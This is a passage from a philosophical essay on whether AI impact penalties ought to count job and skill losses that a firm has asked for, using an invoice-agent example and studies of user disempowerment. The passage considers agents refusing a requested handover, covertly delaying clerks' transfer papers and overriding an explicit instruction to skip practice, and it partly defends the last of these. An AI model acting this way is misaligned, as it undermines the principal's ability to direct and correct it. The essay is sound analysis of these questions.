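Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include feedback that makes the loss worse but leave out feedback that would slow it. People interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, so a steady loss without serious conflict is unlikely. Clerks might strike, or a town might pay to keep its college open. But expectations can also speed up a loss. Jedlička gives the standard example of a sound bank that fails because its customers expect it to. Similarly, a college could close if enough firms expected it to and looked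 elsewhere for staff.

The critical notes also suggest waiting, because a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and respond with the help of better AI. That works only if someone notices the problem while the loss is still reversible. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking figures such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. In the college example, the number of firms taking trainees would fall from 100 to 20 before anything closed, so anyone counting them would have a long warning. But none of the agents' penalties would rise during that time, and reopening the college after it closed would require teachers who still knew the work.

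## Whether requested displacement ought to be penalized

The clerks' lost role and fading skill escape most impact penalties, but that is a fault only if a penalty ought to count them. One can argue that it ought not to when somebody asked for the handover. The argument has three premises:

1. An impact penalty exists to catch effects that the principal would not endorse.
2. The principal endorsed the displacement by asking for it.
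3. The people who bear the displacement are the principal or have agreed to it.

If all this is true, an agent that carries out the handover without a penalty is behaving correctly, and a designer who changed the penalty to count the loss would introduce a fault.

Ordinary thinking about consent supports the argument. *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy* describes a perimeter of rights that protects each person's body, property and life from interference. Consent opens that perimeter for a particular purpose, so a patient's consent lets a surgeon do what would otherwise be assault. *Advance research directives* sets out the view that when A agrees to let B do something, a third party, C, has neither a duty nor a right to stop B. If the firm has agreed to the handover, a designer whose penalty makes the agent refuse it is in C's position.

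The argument depends on the premise about who bears the loss. If a firm asks an agent to tip rubbish into a neighbour's garden, the firm's request doesn't excuse the neighbour's loss.

### People who give no instructions

If the penalty counted losses that the principal had endorsed, then at a weight of 260 the invoice agent would refuse the handover even though the firm had plainly told it what to do. The agent would also be harder to correct. If the firm changed its mind, the agent might refuse to retrain the clerks, because a measure that counts all changes can penalize retraining too.

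Penalizing requested displacement also looks paternalistic, because it replaces the manager's idea of a well-run firm with the designer's. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) warn in *Who's in Charge?*, a study of conversations with Anthropic's Claude models, that an AI may disempower users by substituting its own value judgments for theirs, even with good intentions.

Neither complaint is decisive. The firm can still correct an agent that openly declines a job if it can lower the agent's penalty weight or switch the agent off. The agent that delays the clerks' transfer papers is more worrying, because it works against a decision the firm has already made. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reports an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Delaying the papers would break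 that rule, but an open refusal would not necessarily do so.

Paternalism means restricting people for their own good. An agent that refuses to do a shopkeeper's bookkeeping so that she stays in practice is paternalistic. An agent that refuses to replace the clerks restricts the manager for the sake of other people, which may be presumptuous but is not paternalistic.

Research on side effects also gives some support to the idea that a penalty should protect people who give the agent no instructions. In the sushi restaurant test, the agent fails if it takes the dish off the belt, and the person who would go hungry is a customer who gave it no instructions. If the penalty protects her only because the designers expect any principal to want customers to eat, she loses that protection as soon as a principal wants something else, which is when she needs it. The premise that a penalty serves only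 the principal is therefore reasonable for the principal's own losses but doubtful for everyone else's.

Even someone who rejects the premise has a practical reason not to penalize the loss that the request entails. If this penalty makes the agent refuse to work, the firm will probably lower the penalty's weight. Lowering it from 260 to 240 would be enough, but an impatient firm might lower it to 5, and at that weight the agent also discards the clerks' manual.

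### What the principal endorsed

A manager who says "approve the invoices yourself" has endorsed the handover, but he may not have endorsed the loss of the two future tasks. O'Neill (2001), in *Informed Consent and Genetic Information*, calls consent "referentially opaque" because people consent to specific propositions, which describe only limited aspects of a situation, and their consent does not transfer even to closely related propositions. Oedipus agreed to marry Jocasta, who was his mother, but he never agreed to marry his mother. The manager may likewise agree to let the agent approve every invoice without agreeing to an arrangement that leaves nobody able to check the agent, even if the two turn out to be the same arrangement.

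The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* also defines consent as consent to an act under a certain description. On a strict reading, this limits endorsement even more than the failure test does. The manager's instruction entails that the clerks will no longer approve invoices but does not mention it, so one could doubt that he endorsed even that. But nobody can list every description of an act in advance, so a standard this strict would leave almost nothing endorsed. O'Neill concludes that there are limits to what informed consent can justify.

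Whether the manager's consent is valid may also depend on how much he understands. *Contentment is not consent*, an article about the confinement of disabled people, draws on the philosopher Dougherty's principle that a person gives valid consent only if she is in a good enough position to decide, which includes understanding the risks, benefits and alternatives. A patient who shares no language with her medic cannot give valid consent, however much goodwill there is between them. By this standard, a manager who has never heard of the practice mornings cannot validly consent to losing the clerks' skill, because he does not know the alternative.

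Others separate whether consent is valid from how well the person understood what they were agreeing to. *Advance research directives* describes their view that consent is something people do by communicating with each other, not the private act of a fully informed person. On this view, the manager's yes may be valid even if he never thought about anyone's skill. But he would still be agreeing to what he and the agent had discussed, so the disagreement affects whether he authorized the handover more than how far his authorization extends.

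People may also request something without thinking it is good. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports on a lecture in which Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said that people in the industry largely accept a future in which AI takes increasing control of companies and governing bodies because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good. A firm may likewise replace its clerks with AI because it expects all its competitors to do so. It has requested the handover, but it might have preferred that no firm did this.

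### Approval and regret

A principal who approves of a handover today may regret it later. The best evidence on this comes from *Who's in Charge?* (January 2026), in which Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025. One model filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest on a scale from "none" to "severe". In a validation test, more than 95% of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human's.

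Sharma and colleagues call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically her own, or her actions do not fit her values. It is seldom possible to tell someone's values from a transcript, so they mainly measured the potential for these distortions. The potential for distorted action is closest to delegation. It arises when a user largely leaves actions that involve her values to the AI, for instance by having it write her messages to her partner.

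| What may be distorted | Severe potential | Signs of actual distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 conversations | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | About 1 in 5,600 |

The actual rates are probably higher, because a user who regrets something may never tell the AI. Even at the low reported rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs.

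Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but under 1% of those about software development. The rate in business and finance was about 1.2%, according to Anthropic's summary of the study, so work like the clerks' is towards the safer end.

Users asked Claude what they should do, or asked for a script, and usually accepted the answer, so Claude seldom had to push them. Anthropic describes them as "voluntarily ceding" their agency while Claude went along.

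In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs up than average, whichever of the three kinds it was. The share was well below average when the transcript showed that a user's actions or value judgments had actually become distorted. Many of those transcripts included expressions of regret, and some users said that a message they had sent "wasn't me". But users who had adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings.

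One could take the high ratings as evidence against a penalty. Sharma and colleagues accept that the ratings may reflect a robust human desire to defer, and they do not regard deference as a harm in itself. They also do not treat every lost skill as a harm. Someone who has GPS but can no longer navigate by the stars is not disempowered in their sense, and the clerks' fading skill might not count either. The manager has more to worry about if nobody can check the agent, because he may then come to believe something false about his firm's payments.

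The ratings are imperfect evidence. Users choose which conversations to rate, they rate each conversation as a whole, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer. All the data come from one company's product, and the researchers could not follow a user from one conversation to the next. In the rated sample, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not tell whether this was due to the models, the users, or the kinds of conversations users chose to rate.

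Even so, the pattern gives designers a reason not to rely on approval when deciding what a penalty should cover. The clerks' skill lapses in month 5, so a manager who rates the handover in month 1 has nothing to regret yet. A self-adjusting penalty weight that rose only when he disapproved would keep falling during those first months.

The designer could ask for the rating later, which should catch some regret but would not catch harm that people fail to notice. If nobody at the firm can tell a sound payment from a bad one, the manager may be as satisfied in the second year as in the first month.

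Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which predicts how people would rate an answer and supplies a reward for training other models. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, sampled 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used a preference model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to pick the best. Choosing from more answers did not change the rate of disempowering answers much. The preference model did not favour such answers as strongly as the raw ratings might suggest, but it did not reliably prevent them either. The automatic grader was noisy, and the prompts were not typical of real use. Sharma and colleagues suggest training on users' long-term outcomes and having assistants check in with users occasionally.

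### Giving up later choices

Consent is especially hard to interpret when people use it to give up future choices. The extreme case is a contract to sell oneself into slavery. People normally respect a person's choices because they value her freedom, and because her choice is evidence that what she chose is good for her, or at least bearable. A slave contract ends the freedom that was the reason for respecting it. Once it is in force, her staying is no longer evidence that she wants to stay, because she cannot leave.

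The point about evidence applies to the invoices on a far smaller scale. While the clerks can still do the work, the firm can return the queue to them, so keeping the agent is a sign that the firm is content. After month 5 it cannot easily go back, and keeping the agent is weaker evidence of what it wants. The firm could limit how long the handover lasts, as some liberal thinkers have proposed for contracts of personal service. The handover might expire at the end of month 3 unless the manager renewed it. Month 6 would be too late, because the clerks could no longer do the work. Practice mornings would also help the clerks stay able to take the queue back.

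Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, fears a similar loss for humanity. He imagines an AI that is much more intelligent than people and acts in their best interests. People hand over one decision after another because the AI decides better than they would, and they gradually lose the ability to decide. They end up living as if under a conservatorship, in which a guardian decides for someone judged unable to. Krook holds that no reward can adequately compensate for a loss of autonomy. He compares people who would accept comfort in exchange to the "happy slaves" American slaveholders described when defending slavery.

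An impact penalty based on Krook's view would need a weight so large that no task reward could offset it. That is plausible for losing all control over one's life, but not for losing control over a single task. For example, few people would say that nothing could make up for letting software choose their route to work.

His argument also has an internal difficulty, because if autonomy is worth more than any reward, it would be logical for people to keep deciding for themselves and accept worse results. Yet he expects this to become illogical once the AI decides better. The danger he describes is more convincing if people misjudge what they are giving up, as some of the users who regretted their messages seem to have done.

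### Who bears the loss

The people who bear the displacement caused by a handover have agreed to that displacement in some cases but not in others, even when the measured deviation is the same.

A shopkeeper who has always approved her own invoices may tell an agent to do it from now on. She is both the principal and the person who loses the role. If two of her ten future tasks become impossible, she bears the loss, and she also gets the 50-point benefit. If the agent refused, it would be protecting her only from her own decision. She may not know about the two tasks, but the agent can tell her.

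At the firm, the gains and losses fall on different people. The firm loses the two future tasks, and it can accept that loss for itself. The clerks lose their part in the work, perhaps their pay, and a skill that another employer might have wanted. They signed contracts that allow the firm to reassign or dismiss them, which may count as agreeing in advance. But if consent to something under one description is not consent to it under another, a clerk who accepted that her employer might reorganise the office did not thereby agree to lose her trade to software.

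The firm may not need her consent to end the role, just as a customer doesn't need the baker's consent to stop buying bread. But people who encourage others to build their plans around an arrangement take on obligations to them that remain even when other considerations outweigh them. If the firm encouraged its clerks to specialise in invoices, it may be free to replace them but still owe them notice, retraining or the chance to stay in practice.

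A clerk's silence does not amount to agreement. *Contentment is not consent* argues that the absence of an objection cannot replace valid consent, whereas an objection has moral and legal force even from someone who could not have consented. Confinement is much more serious than losing a role, so a clerk's objection does not give her a veto, but it does give the firm a reason to reconsider the losses it could avoid.

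The premise is weakest for public bodies. Suppose a city council tells an agent to replace three officials who decide claims for housing support. Two of the ten future tasks need an official who can reconsider a claim by hand, such as when the records are wrong. The officials are in much the same position as the clerks, but the claimants are the ones who lose those two tasks. The claimants rely on the officials, have not individually agreed to anything, and cannot take their claims to another council. The council is not entitled to treat this as its own affair, because it holds its powers on their behalf.

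An elected council can still agree to things for its citizens in a way that a firm cannot for its clerks, provided that it decides openly and voters can reverse the decision. Voters can reverse it sensibly only if somebody outside the system understands how the system works. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports the historian Yuval Noah Harari's fear that people will stop understanding finance, politics and science. If only the three officials could recognise a bad decision on a claim, voters might keep the right to object but be unable to tell when they should.

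Even here, a penalty that makes the agent refuse would be a poor remedy. It would give the unelected designers who chose its weight a veto over the council. If the weight were too low to stop the handover, the entailed loss would cancel out and the penalty would not help the claimants.

### Tasks and authority

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly about handing over decisions on a much larger scale. Mills reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters compared this to self-driving cars, which people ought to use once the evidence shows they are safer than human drivers. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Castro reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a gradual handover a "terrible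 idea".

Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei said in February, according to Mills, that "we really want to turn it over" to AI when lives or safety are at stake. But he called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and wrote that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". He accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Axios stood by its report.

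Amodei opposes having an AI govern society, but considers it clearly desirable in many cases for an AI to carry out a task such as driving a car or designing a drug. Handling the invoices is such a task. The housing claims are harder to classify, because deciding them is both a task and a small part of government.

In *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), Amodei also says it may make sense to slow or stop some deployments to limit job disruption. A company or government could make that decision after looking at many deployments together, which an agent handling one firm's invoices cannot do.

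### A middle position

These considerations favour having the agent carry out the request and disclose or reduce any losses that the request does not require, while institutions decide how much total displacement is acceptable.

In the invoice example, the designer would exempt the end of the clerks' role but still count their skill and the manual. If the handover is again treated as a single event, the agent incurs no penalty as long as it holds practice mornings and keeps the manual. The designer could then raise the penalty's weight to 10,000 to protect the clerks' skill firmly, and the agent would still do the job the firm asked for.

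Disclosure is enough when the person told about the loss is the one who would bear it. Once told that two future tasks are at risk, the shopkeeper can decide that practice isn't worth the trouble. The manager can make the same decision about the firm's two tasks, but he cannot waive the clerks' interest in keeping a skill that other employers value. To protect that interest, the agent should arrange the practice by default and tell the clerks that they could lose the skill without it.

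Institutions can hear from the clerks, the trainees and the claimants before deciding, which is not possible through a penalty weight alone. A legislature might require notice before a large handover, and a group of firms might pay to keep the training college open. But institutions may act too late, and firms that profit from delegation have a reason to resist them. If institutions fail, the college will close even if every agent follows the middle position faithfully.

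The division also becomes difficult if the manager widens his request to "replace the clerks, and don't waste time on practice". The loss of skill is then part of what he asked for, although much of it falls on other people. An agent that insisted on the practice mornings would be resisting an explicit instruction, but the firm would still get its handover, for 3 points less. This is far milder than refusing the job, and insofar as the agent is protecting the clerks, it is not paternalistic.
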